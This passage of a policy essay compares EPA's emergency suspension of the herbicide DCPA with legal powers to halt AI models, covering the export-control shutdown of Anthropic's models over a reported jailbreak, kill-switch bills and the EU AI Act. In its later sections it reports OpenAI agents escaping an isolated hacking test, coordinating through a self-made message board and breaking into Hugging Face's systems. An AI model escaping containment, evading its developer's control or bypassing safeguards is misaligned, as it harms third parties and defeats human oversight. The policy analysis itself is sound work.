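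EPA continued that case because other studies were still missing. It suspended the registration in August 2023 and lifted the suspension in November, after AMVAC supplied the data. The suspension affected only the concentrated ingredient that AMVAC sold to manufacturers of DCPA products. Growers could keep spraying the finished herbicide throughout.

The results of the thyroid study were worrying because the fetuses were so much more sensitive than their mothers. The table compares the study's doses with EPA's estimates for people, using figures from the order in the Federal Register:

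| Milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day | What it represents |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | The most EPA would accept for a worker, using a safety margin of 100 |
| 0.1 | No harmful effect on fetal rats |
| 1 | Lower thyroid hormone levels in fetal rats |
| 2.42 | The highest estimated exposure of a worker handling DCPA |
| 10 | No harmful thyroid effect in the mother rats |

A pregnant worker could therefore absorb enough to affect her fetus without noticing anything. Too little thyroid hormone before birth can lead to low birth weight, a lower IQ and poor motor skills. EPA took this from general research on thyroid hormones and cited no study of children exposed to DCPA. Such evidence would be hard to get, because the effects might not be obvious at birth and people would probably not connect them with a pesticide years later.

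EPA published its assessment of the risks to people in May 2023. As with dinoseb, it calculated margins of safety and wanted them to be at least 100:

- **People mixing, loading or spraying DCPA:** 37 of 39 kinds of work fell short, even with the best available protection. The lowest margin was 0.065.
- **People entering treated fields:** Margins on the day of spraying were between 0.08 and 5.6. The label let workers back in after 12 hours, but for many crops and tasks the fields stayed unsafe for 25 days or more.
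- **Neighbours:** Margins at the edge of the field were between 0.4 and 1, and some were still too low 300 feet away.

Some of these margins were lower than dinoseb's, which EPA had put at about 3 for people spraying emerged peas. But the margins alone do not show which chemical was more dangerous, because dinoseb had visibly deformed the rabbits' young, whereas the main finding for DCPA was a change in hormone levels.

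EPA gave inconsistent figures for the size of the gap. Its August 2024 announcement put some pregnant workers' exposure at four to 20 times the level it considered safe for a fetus, while the order's highest estimate is over 2,000 times the 0.001 in the table. The announcement may have referred to more typical work or used a different baseline, but it gives no explanation.

### The label talks

AMVAC tried to keep DCPA on the market by restricting its use. In July 2023 it asked to drop turf uses, and that December EPA cancelled most of the company's DCPA products at AMVAC's request. In April and May 2024 AMVAC offered to limit the remaining product to radishes and certain brassicas in California and Arizona.

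By May the talks had dealt with two of the three groups at risk:

| People at risk | AMVAC's main offer | Was EPA satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | A 200-foot buffer, with sprayer booms kept low | Yes |
| People entering treated fields | No spraying over transplanted crops | Yes |
| People mixing, loading or spraying | Enclosed equipment, spraying only in bands along the rows, and a daily limit on how much each person could handle | No |

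For the last group, enclosed equipment and spraying in bands raised the margin to between 32 and 41, and the daily limit raised it to 98. EPA wanted 100, but it rejected the offer because it thought it could not enforce the daily limit, not because of the two-point shortfall. One person might mix the product, load it, spray it and clean the equipment, and nobody had to record how much each worker handled.

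This was a reasonable concern, though EPA might have solved part of it by requiring such records. When EPA discussed AMVAC's buffer for neighbours in the order, it used a target of 30 instead of 100 without explaining why, which may have been a mistake. If 30 had been the right target for workers too, they would have met it without any daily limit.

### Why the halt in sales did not remove the need for an order

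AMVAC said in April 2024 that it would not resume sales of DCPA until EPA approved a new label. EPA gave two main reasons for suspending the pesticide anyway.

AMVAC had promised to stop selling DCPA, but growers could still legally spray the unknown amount already on farms under the old label, which had none of the new restrictions. EPA could not order a recall, because that power covers only products it has suspended and cancelled. AMVAC could also resume sales whenever it liked. FIFRA gave EPA no way to enforce the company's promise, and the agency said it could not check whether AMVAC was keeping it.

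The halt in sales weakened EPA's case in one respect. At the usual rate, growers would use about 28,000 pounds of DCPA in the four months EPA expected a suspension hearing to take. Four months after sales stopped, they may not have had that much left. EPA estimated neither the remaining stock nor how many pregnant women might be exposed to it. In the dinoseb order, it had at least estimated how many women applied the chemical.

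But a smaller stock also made the ban less of a burden. Growers who could not buy more DCPA would soon have had to manage without it anyway, so the order took away only their last few applications. It mainly removed AMVAC's option to resume sales. The remaining stock could still do lasting harm, since EPA believed that even a brief change in thyroid hormones at a critical stage of pregnancy might permanently affect a child.

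### Whether a danger known for fifteen months was an emergency

EPA Administrator Michael Regan's order, dated 2 August 2024 and announced on 6 August, banned the sale and use of DCPA on every crop. By then, EPA had known about the risks to workers for almost fifteen months and had possessed the thyroid study for two years.

Judge Harvey's definition of an emergency does not depend on how long the agency has known about a danger, so DCPA could still qualify. California growers planted brassicas all year and applied DCPA every month, so people would have been exposed throughout a hearing, whereas dinoseb use in the Northwest would not have exposed people for that whole period.

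But EPA would have had time for a hearing if it had started earlier. On 27 March 2024, it sent AMVAC a letter that mentioned suspension as one option. If it had sent a notice of ordinary suspension instead, it would have had a final order by 26 May at the pace of the aldrin and dieldrin case, or by 22 August at the pace of the heptachlor and chlordane case. AMVAC could have had its hearing before the ban, which would have started at most about three weeks later than it did.

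A hearing might take longer now than it did in those cases. EPA's case over the missing data took sixteen months from notice to suspension, although the issue was much narrower than whether DCPA was an imminent hazard. But if hearings are now that slow, EPA had more reason to begin one in May 2023.

EPA's best defence is that it spent most of the fifteen months on useful work. It took public comments from June 2023 and reviewed AMVAC's successive proposals, which solved some of the problems. If courts held such talks against the agency, it might learn to ban first and negotiate later. This defence is stronger for the period up to May 2024 than for the three months after AMVAC's last offer. By then, EPA had already warned the public about DCPA, on 1 April, and the Environmental Protection Network (2024), a group of former EPA officials, had urged it to go further.

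AMVAC had little reason to complain about the delay, since it had delivered the thyroid study more than six years late. The growers had a better complaint, because they had not caused any of the delay and lost the use of DCPA immediately. But waiting for a hearing would have prolonged a delay that had already left farmworkers exposed.

### An order written with the courts in mind

EPA had clearly studied its defeat over dinoseb. It cited *Love v. Thomas* for the kind of "rough and ready balancing" it had to do, and organised its findings around Harvey's five factors. It also examined DCPA's benefits for each group of crops:

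| Growers | Expected effect of losing DCPA |
|---|---|
| Bok choy, collards and kale | Loss of up to 20 per cent of gross revenue |
| Broccoli and similar crops grown from seed, with enough labour for extra weeding | About $40 an acre, or 1 per cent of gross revenue |
| The same crops without that labour | Over $700 an acre, or 9 per cent of gross revenue |
| Green onions and leeks in California | Lower yields and more weeding by hand; no estimate in dollars |
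| Dry bulb onions and shallots | No loss of revenue from switching herbicides |

EPA reviewed DCPA far more carefully than it had dinoseb. It consulted the Department of Agriculture, used a report by University of California faculty and considered which substitutes each state allowed. Pendimethalin, for example, could replace DCPA on green onions in most of the country, but California did not allow that use. EPA also noted that growers paid $113 an acre for DCPA when other herbicides cost between $4 and $90, which suggested that some growers could not easily replace it.

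EPA then concluded that shoppers would hardly notice the ban, because brassicas and onions trade internationally and world prices were unlikely to rise. With dinoseb, it had used national averages to play down growers' losses, but this time it acknowledged that some growers might suffer substantially and even stop growing these crops. If prices stayed the same, growers would have to bear the extra costs themselves.

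The balancing was still rough, because EPA did not add up the growers' losses or estimate how many children the ban would protect. A reader therefore can't check whether the benefits exceeded the costs. EPA also exempted no crop, not even California's green onions, because it had found no practicable way to use DCPA without an imminent hazard. But the Ninth Circuit had required EPA only to consider the growers' losses, not to value them precisely, so this order would probably have met its standard.

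### Withdrawal, returns and leftover stock

No court had to rule on the suspension. On 19 August, less than two weeks after the announcement, AMVAC asked EPA to cancel its remaining DCPA registrations. EPA published the request on 29 August and received three comments. The cancellation took effect on 23 October, according to EPA's *Dimethyl Tetrachloroterephthalate (DCPA); Final Cancellation Order for Pesticide Registrations* (2024). That was eleven weeks after the emergency order, whereas EPA had expected a contested cancellation hearing to take at least 18 months. The agency's accounts of the cancellation mention no request for a suspension hearing or lawsuit.

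The ban on using existing stocks became permanent. AMVAC began collecting the product in September and refunded distributors, retailers and growers for unopened containers. Growers with other losses on the product can seek compensation from the government under the rules Congress left in place in 1988. EPA will pay only for the pesticide itself, up to its market value just before the order, and not for transport or lost crops, so a kale grower who loses a fifth of a season's revenue gets nothing for that loss. The compensation that once worried EPA is now a minor expense for the government, at least when the manufacturer is solvent.

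Some DCPA may have been exported. EPA evidently thought this possible, because it deducts any money from export sales when it calculates a grower's claim. AMVAC announced that it would also cancel its registrations in other countries, which should limit the market. The US cancellation did not change the legal limits for DCPA residues on food. As of December 2025, EPA still said only that it might need to change them in the future, and that it generally starts to revoke such limits once imported food no longer needs them.

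Crowell & Moring suggested in August 2024 that the order might encourage EPA to use its emergency power more often. EPA is not known to have issued another emergency suspension since. DCPA was unusually easy to suspend because it had one manufacturer, a small market and a study that the manufacturer had supplied. A company with more sales to protect would have had more reason to demand a hearing or go to court.

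## Powers to halt AI models in current law and bills

FIFRA lets EPA halt a pesticide, but as of December 2026, Congress has passed no law that expressly lets an agency halt an AI model. Several bills would create such a power. The federal government has already made one company withdraw two models by using export controls, which exist mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands.

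Under FIFRA, some suspensions follow a hearing and others come before one. This distinction is also useful for sorting powers over AI, although some of those powers involve no hearing at all.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 was the public version of Claude Mythos 5, a large language model from the US developer Anthropic, according to the Brennan Center (2026). On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Late that day, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

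The order barred only foreigners from using the models, but Anthropic presumably could not sort its customers by nationality overnight, so it halted access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reported that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, and described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Fable 5 had safeguards that limited its use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Much of what is public about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look small. But if its account is right, it had to comply with the order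 without seeing the evidence it needed to respond.

The order was also a poor match for the alleged danger. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could, and banning foreign users would not have prevented that. The Commerce Department probably targeted foreigners because that was what export controls allowed. The general shutdown did more to address the jailbreak than the order required. The jailbreak is also a weaker reason for stopping Mythos 5, which was not the public version.

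The halt began on the day of the order, which left no time for a formal hearing beforehand. Anthropic's chances of getting one afterwards were not much better, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual federal rules on agency hearings and court review. Under the export regulations, a company can generally appeal within 45 days to a senior official in the same department, but the official does not have to hold a hearing, and the order normally stays in force during the appeal. The company can still argue in court that an order is unconstitutional or exceeds the department's powers. Dow got a much fuller review in 1979, when a judge heard testimony on EPA's evidence.

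Access to the models returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the order, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System". The fixed steps of a pesticide suspension hearing take 27 days, not counting the time spent hearing evidence, so even a company with a right to such a hearing might not have had a decision before access returned.

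*Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, called the decision "entirely arbitrary". It said a jailbreak report from Amazon had apparently prompted the order, and criticized the government for having no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. It also said the administration's poor relationship with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether the motive was safety at all.

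That reaction was early and hostile, and a lack of published thresholds does not show the danger was imaginary. EPA had no numerical threshold for an emergency in 1979 either, but it had to publish its reasons, and a court could check whether they had any foundation.

In a statement in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

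### Pressure without an order

President Trump had issued an executive order on AI in the same month. According to Lawfare, it called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Just Security noted that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing. It argued that the administration could not lawfully have required licenses without a statute, and it expected the courts to block any attempt.

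The administration may be able to get much the same result without mandatory licensing. On 26 June, while Anthropic's two models were still unavailable, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. It limited the release under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI almost certainly knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, but that does not prove it was the reason.

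The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress called the framework voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Also in August, a group of senators used the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, to ask for a public framework in law, so that companies and their customers would know the rules and the government could still act quickly against real risks.

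EPA put similar pressure on AMVAC over DCPA, but AMVAC could read in FIFRA what findings EPA would have to make, and it knew it could demand a hearing if EPA carried out its threat. An AI developer that agrees to delay a model under an unpublished framework has no order to challenge, and its customers have even less recourse.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

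**The SAFE AI Act**, the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, is a discussion draft from Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

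The Secretary could also issue emergency orders. In the sponsors' release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That wording covers two of Judge Harvey's five factors, the severity and immediacy of the harm. It leaves out how likely the harm must be and whether the Secretary must consider what users would lose. The release includes a promise of due process but doesn't specify whether companies would get it before or after a halt.

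According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft's emergency power would start almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months. During that time, the Secretary could halt a model but would have few or none of the standards and inspections meant to show whether it was dangerous. Emergency decisions could therefore rest on much the same kind of evidence as the order against Anthropic.

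The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, slow development without stopping it. The Center could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or what goes into developing them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

**The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. This resembles the registration of a new pesticide more than the suspension of an old one, because the product stays off the market while officials decide. A slow decision would therefore cost the company sales, which it does not do in an ordinary suspension.

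A regulator that approves AI models in advance still needs the power to halt them. A model could pass its tests and turn out to be dangerous a month later, just as a pesticide could turn out to be dangerous decades after EPA registered it. Hashim and colleagues do not describe how the regulator would withdraw an approval, or whether the model would stay available in the meantime.

**The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the original bill in July. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July bill included an emergency authority.

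The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a test that closely resembles FIFRA's. A model's risks are acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. But only catastrophes count as risks. To count as a catastrophe, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done something on a short list, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or evading its developer's control.

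Suppose criminals used a model to rob 1,000 small companies in separate attacks, each costing $2 million. The damage would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. EPA, by contrast, can add up small harms to many people, as it did with EDB in bread.

The bill defines urgency more loosely than FIFRA, which requires at least the exposure to occur before the cancellation case or the hearing ends. The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, the word "imminent" would exclude very little, because the disaster itself could be far off. For example, a model on sale today that could foreseeably help someone build a biological weapon in five years arguably poses a present risk.

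The table shows what is known about each bill's procedure. "Not stated" means that neither the SAFE sponsors' release nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues gives the information, though the bill itself may.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unacceptable danger before release; serious and immediate danger for an emergency halt | Release requires approval | A dangerous model; the July text defines "imminent catastrophic risk" |
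| Decision-maker | Commerce Secretary | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Testing | Government evaluators | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Notice and hearing | Due process promised; timing not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Time limit on a halt | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Court review | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
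| Penalties | Civil penalties, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Not stated | Not stated |

### Kill switches and state laws

The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill, deals mainly with emergencies. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident in which two of its models had escaped its control. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models.

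A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The department would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the department could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

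FIFRA has nothing like the first requirement. A farmer can stop spraying, but a company might not be able to stop a model quickly unless it had prepared to do so. The choice between slowing, suspending and shutting down could also let officials match the order to the danger.

The idea has some support from House Republican leadership. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

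In September, senators were negotiating a separate draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Unlike the three bills above, it would have overridden state AI laws. Hashim and Irwin thought a reported bill from Senators Thune and Klobuchar, probably the same one, was far from agreement.

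States have mostly focused on disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California published recommendations for stronger rules in November 2026. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that these and the federal proposals would allow emergency shutdowns without defining what would trigger them. The July FRONTIER text defines the trigger, but broadly enough that the objection still has some force.

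### Earlier bills

Some earlier bills relied on controlling the release of models. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have required the Department of Energy to test models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Nobody could have released such a model, even as open source, unless its developer took part in the testing programme. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the penalty would have been $1 million a day, and the programme would have ended after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

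As LegisLetter describes it, that ban applied to any model whose developer refused to take part in the testing, even a harmless one. Developers that took part could apparently release a model even if the tests showed it was dangerous. The testing was meant to give Congress evidence for later rules.

California's legislature took a different approach in 2024 with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their largest models down completely, and it would have let the state's attorney general ask a court for an injunction. A judge would have decided whether to stop a model, and could have issued a temporary restraining order in an urgent case. Under FIFRA, by contrast, the official who alleges the danger also issues the order.

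The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, had proposed much stronger emergency powers earlier that year. Its model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, would have let the President or the head of a new AI agency stop dangerous AI work in an emergency.

### The European Union's two routes

The European Union already has a law with something like both kinds of pesticide suspension. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". Oddly, the Act sets a more specific condition for the milder step of demanding measures to reduce a risk. An evaluation must first have raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU.

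The Commission's AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company promises to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. EPA could not do the same with AMVAC's promise to stop selling DCPA.

The Act's hearing rule comes from the EU's general law on product safety checks. A company normally gets at least ten working days to give its views before a measure takes effect. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The rule does not define urgency by how much harm would occur in those ten days, although the period is so short that few dangers would justify skipping it.

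The Commission can fine a company that ignores its request up to 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to reply before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Sorting the powers

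| Power | Status in December 2026 | When the company is heard |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls, as used against Anthropic | In force | After the halt, if at all |
| US voluntary framework | In use but unpublished | No formal hearing known |
| EU AI Act | In force | Before the halt, or afterwards if urgent |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Probably both routes, but the timing is not stated |
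| MONITOR Act | Proposed | The model stays off the market until approved; any hearing is not stated |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill proposed | Unclear; the July version had an emergency power |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Probably after the halt |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Proposed in 2025 | No release unless the developer takes part |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Normally before the halt, in court |

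The SAFE AI Act is the most likely of the American bills to create a two-tier halt power, because it contains an ordinary power to block releases and a separate emergency power. But the ordinary power seems to apply mainly before release. If a model already on the market posed a danger that was not immediate, the Secretary might have no equivalent of FIFRA's ordinary suspension, the slower procedure meant for that case.

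## Whether a two-tier halt power suits AI

The case for giving an AI regulator the two powers that EPA has over pesticides rests on five premises:

1. Some AI harms could arrive faster than an expedited hearing.
2. The regulator would have evidence good enough for a preliminary judgment.
3. Officials could undo a mistaken halt at a tolerable cost.
4. The order would reach whatever was causing the harm.
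5. Officials would use the power when they needed it and leave it alone otherwise.

The argument also depends on some AI harms developing slowly. If all of them came suddenly, the halt power that takes effect only after a hearing would be useless.

### How fast AI harm arrives

In the 1970s, the two pesticide suspensions that followed a hearing took 60 and 148 days from notice to order. Computer attacks can be over in hours or days. *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Oren Perez (2026), describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks largely by themselves) escaped from an internal test of hacking ability in July 2026. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they set up a message board, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

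A hearing would have been far too slow to stop this intrusion, and an emergency order might have been too. Hugging Face stopped it without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. So during the attack, an official with full power to halt the models would not have known which company to call.

An emergency power is more useful against harm that builds up over days or weeks, or that could happen again. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before investigators had found the cause. The grounding could not help the people on the two flights that crashed, but it removed the risk of a third crash. Pesticide suspensions had the same limitation, since people had been exposed to each chemical for years before EPA acted.

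AI models also differ from pesticides in how quickly their makers can repair them. Perez reports that access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned in stages, ending on 1 July 2026, after the company trained a program to block the bypass that had worried officials. The repair took less than three weeks, whereas nobody could have repaired dinoseb. A hearing at either of the 1970s speeds would still have been under way when the problem was fixed, so an AI statute would need a much faster one.

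### What the regulator would know

When EPA suspended DCPA, it had a study of fetal rats with measured doses. An AI regulator would depend more on what developers chose to tell it. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that researchers can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, but cannot reproduce the largest AI models in their own laboratories. The people who know most about the risks work inside the companies and have to keep the companies' secrets.

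Pesticide makers also supply much of the data on their own products, and AMVAC delivered its thyroid study more than six years late. But under FIFRA the company must prove its product safe, and EPA can suspend a registration when required data are missing. Federal law puts no comparable duty on AI developers.

A halt power could make developers less open. According to Perez, OpenAI reported in August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the company's own "Critical" level of hacking ability. If a report like that could trigger an immediate government halt, the next company might test less thoroughly or word its results more guardedly.

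The order against Anthropic shows how little evidence officials may offer when no statute tells them what to produce. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, but the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. The company had seen a demonstration in which the bypass turned up a few minor, known software flaws, which it said other public models could find without any bypass.

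That is one side's account, and officials may have known more. Still, in 1979 Dow could challenge a written study before a judge who could hear witnesses about it.

Congress could do a lot about this. Mackenzie Arnold, managing director of US law and policy at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), said at a panel that voluntary company reports had proved insufficient. Arnold called for mandatory incident reports, the ability to investigate serious incidents and more information on how companies use models internally. Hadfield proposes a national register in which developers would confidentially disclose each advanced model's size, training data, test results and known risks. Perez would also use evidence from the banks, hospitals and other businesses that run a model and may see its failures first. If they had credible evidence of a danger, the regulator would have to evaluate it and give a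 reasoned decision by a deadline.

Such rules might give an AI regulator enough information to make the preliminary judgment that FIFRA requires of EPA. Without them, it would often have to act on tips, as it might during the SAFE AI Act's first 18 months.

### What a mistaken halt would cost

The pesticide record offers little reassurance that emergency halts are reversible. The ban on 2,4,5-T lasted almost six years and then became permanent. Some Northwest growers regained limited use of dinoseb, but none of the chemicals in the six confirmed emergency orders returned to general use. EPA may have been right about most of them, but the record contains no example of the agency quickly correcting a mistake.

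A hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls, should be much easier to restore than a suspended pesticide. A developer that has kept its model can switch it back on within hours, but a farmer who misses the spraying season cannot recover it. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) described the whole ban as "weekslong".

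A halt of several weeks matters more for an AI model than for a weedkiller that farmers have used for nearly forty years. If a model is a leading product for nine months before something better replaces it, a 19-day halt takes up 7 per cent of that time, and a 148-day halt, the length of the heptachlor and chlordane proceeding, takes up more than half. Stratfor also warned that limits on releasing and exporting models could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

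Some losses continue after a halt ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Department of the Interior banned deepwater drilling for six months. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, drilling permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, although the spill presumably caused some of this.

Most people who lose access to a model can use another one, as Anthropic's customers could in June. Businesses that have built important work around a particular model are more like the raspberry growers who had no alternative to dinoseb. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* warns them that a federal halt order would be a new risk to their operations.

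The harm therefore seems tolerable if officials halt one model for a few weeks while its rivals stay available. It would be far greater if the officials' reason applied to every model. Anthropic argued that the reason they gave did, because it doubts that any developer can yet make safeguards that nobody can bypass. It said that recalling models over one narrow bypass would stop essentially all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

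### Copies that nobody can recall

A halt order stops the use of a hosted model far more effectively than the use of a pesticide. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm and cut off all its customers that day. By contrast, EPA did not know how much DCPA was in growers' barns.

A halt order is difficult to apply to open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, an order to the developer does not stop others from running their copies. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a plan for restricting models after release but excludes open-source models because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), verifying that everyone has deleted a dangerous model is prohibitively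 difficult. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a few are enough to run it.

These copies are a harder problem than leftover pesticide because they don't run out with use and their owners can make more. Farmers use up a stock of DCPA as they spray it, and the manufacturer can take back what remains.

Hadfield's partial answer is to require businesses to check that a model is registered, perhaps every time they send it a request, so that suspending the registration would work as an "off-switch". This could stop law-abiding companies from using a model that made dangerous mistakes, but criminals would not check. For open-weight models, a suspension could therefore prevent some accidents but very little deliberate misuse.

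To prevent misuse, the government would have to act before the developer published the model's weights. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) favours a licensing system in which developers would make a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe to release, before they started building it. Such a system would resemble pesticide registration and do more to address open-weight models than any emergency power could.

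Hosted agents pose a smaller version of the same problem. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent, including the model, the server that runs the agent's program, the chips and the power supply. Different companies may control them, so an order to one company could leave part of the activity running. If the developer stops the model, for example, other systems may still carry out instructions the model has already sent, and no order can recall a payment or message that has already gone through.

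### Whether officials would use the power properly

EPA's usual fault was acting late. It took eighteen months to suspend soil fumigation with EDB after the chemical turned up in Georgia's groundwater, and it went almost 38 years without using the emergency power. Other regulators can be slow too. The Federal Aviation Administration was the last major aviation regulator to ground the 737 MAX, although it acted only two days after China.

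Perez looked for the same pattern in AI by studying 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms. In 972 of them, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. In 340 of those cases, somebody could have stopped it with existing means but did not. In the other 632, either the technology or the legal authority to stop it was missing, and 506 of these lacked the authority.

These figures are rough. Two language models did the initial coding, the database rarely includes harms that somebody quietly prevented, and Perez counted deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem from the start. The figures also offer less support for a new halt power over agents than the total suggests. In 30 of the 35 cases where an agent or other autonomous system kept running for lack of a means to stop it, the missing means was technical, so officials with more authority would still have had no control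 to use.

Critics of government control worry more that a halt power would be used too much than too little. Transformer reported a suspicion that the June order was partly meant to hurt Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the administration over safeguards on military use of its models. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, warns that an administration that vets models before release can extract concessions from developers, which could become a way to restrict speech. EPA's history does little to ease these concerns, because presidents have had far less reason to care what a weedkiller company thinks, and AI models, unlike weedkillers, answer questions about politics.

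One reply is that the government already has this leverage. It used export controls against Anthropic, and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a wider habit of intervening company by company without clear rules. A statute that required written findings and prompt review would make a reprisal harder to disguise. But this works only if the statute replaces the older methods. Otherwise, officials who failed the new test could still use export controls, and the statute would only add to their powers.

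### Where pesticides are a poor guide

Six confirmed emergency orders, covering five chemicals and all issued by one agency, are a small sample to learn from. Courts ruled on whether EPA had justified its emergency action in only two disputes, over the 1979 orders and over dinoseb. In the first, Judge Harvey made it clear that he would have decided differently if the choice had been his.

Some of the lessons also depend on farming seasons. Judge Kozinski could fault EPA for not studying peas and berries over the winter because nobody would spray them until spring. People use AI models every day, so an AI regulator would seldom have months to study a danger while nobody was exposed to it.

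EPA could also measure doses and calculate margins of safety from them. Nobody has a similar figure for the chance that a model will help someone carry out an attack. A model can also become more dangerous after release, whereas DCPA in a closed container did not change after EPA assessed it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people find ways to improve a finished model, for example by giving it new tools or building it into an agent.

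Substitutes also work differently for AI. Growers had many competing products, and a weedkiller can kill weeds well without harming a fetus. With AI, the useful ability and the dangerous one may be the same. A programmer and a criminal both want a model that finds software flaws, so a rival model good enough for the programmer is probably good enough for the criminal. Competition between developers therefore makes a halt less disruptive but also less effective. If Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same flaws, the June order improved safety very little.

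### Injunctions, liability and voluntary pauses

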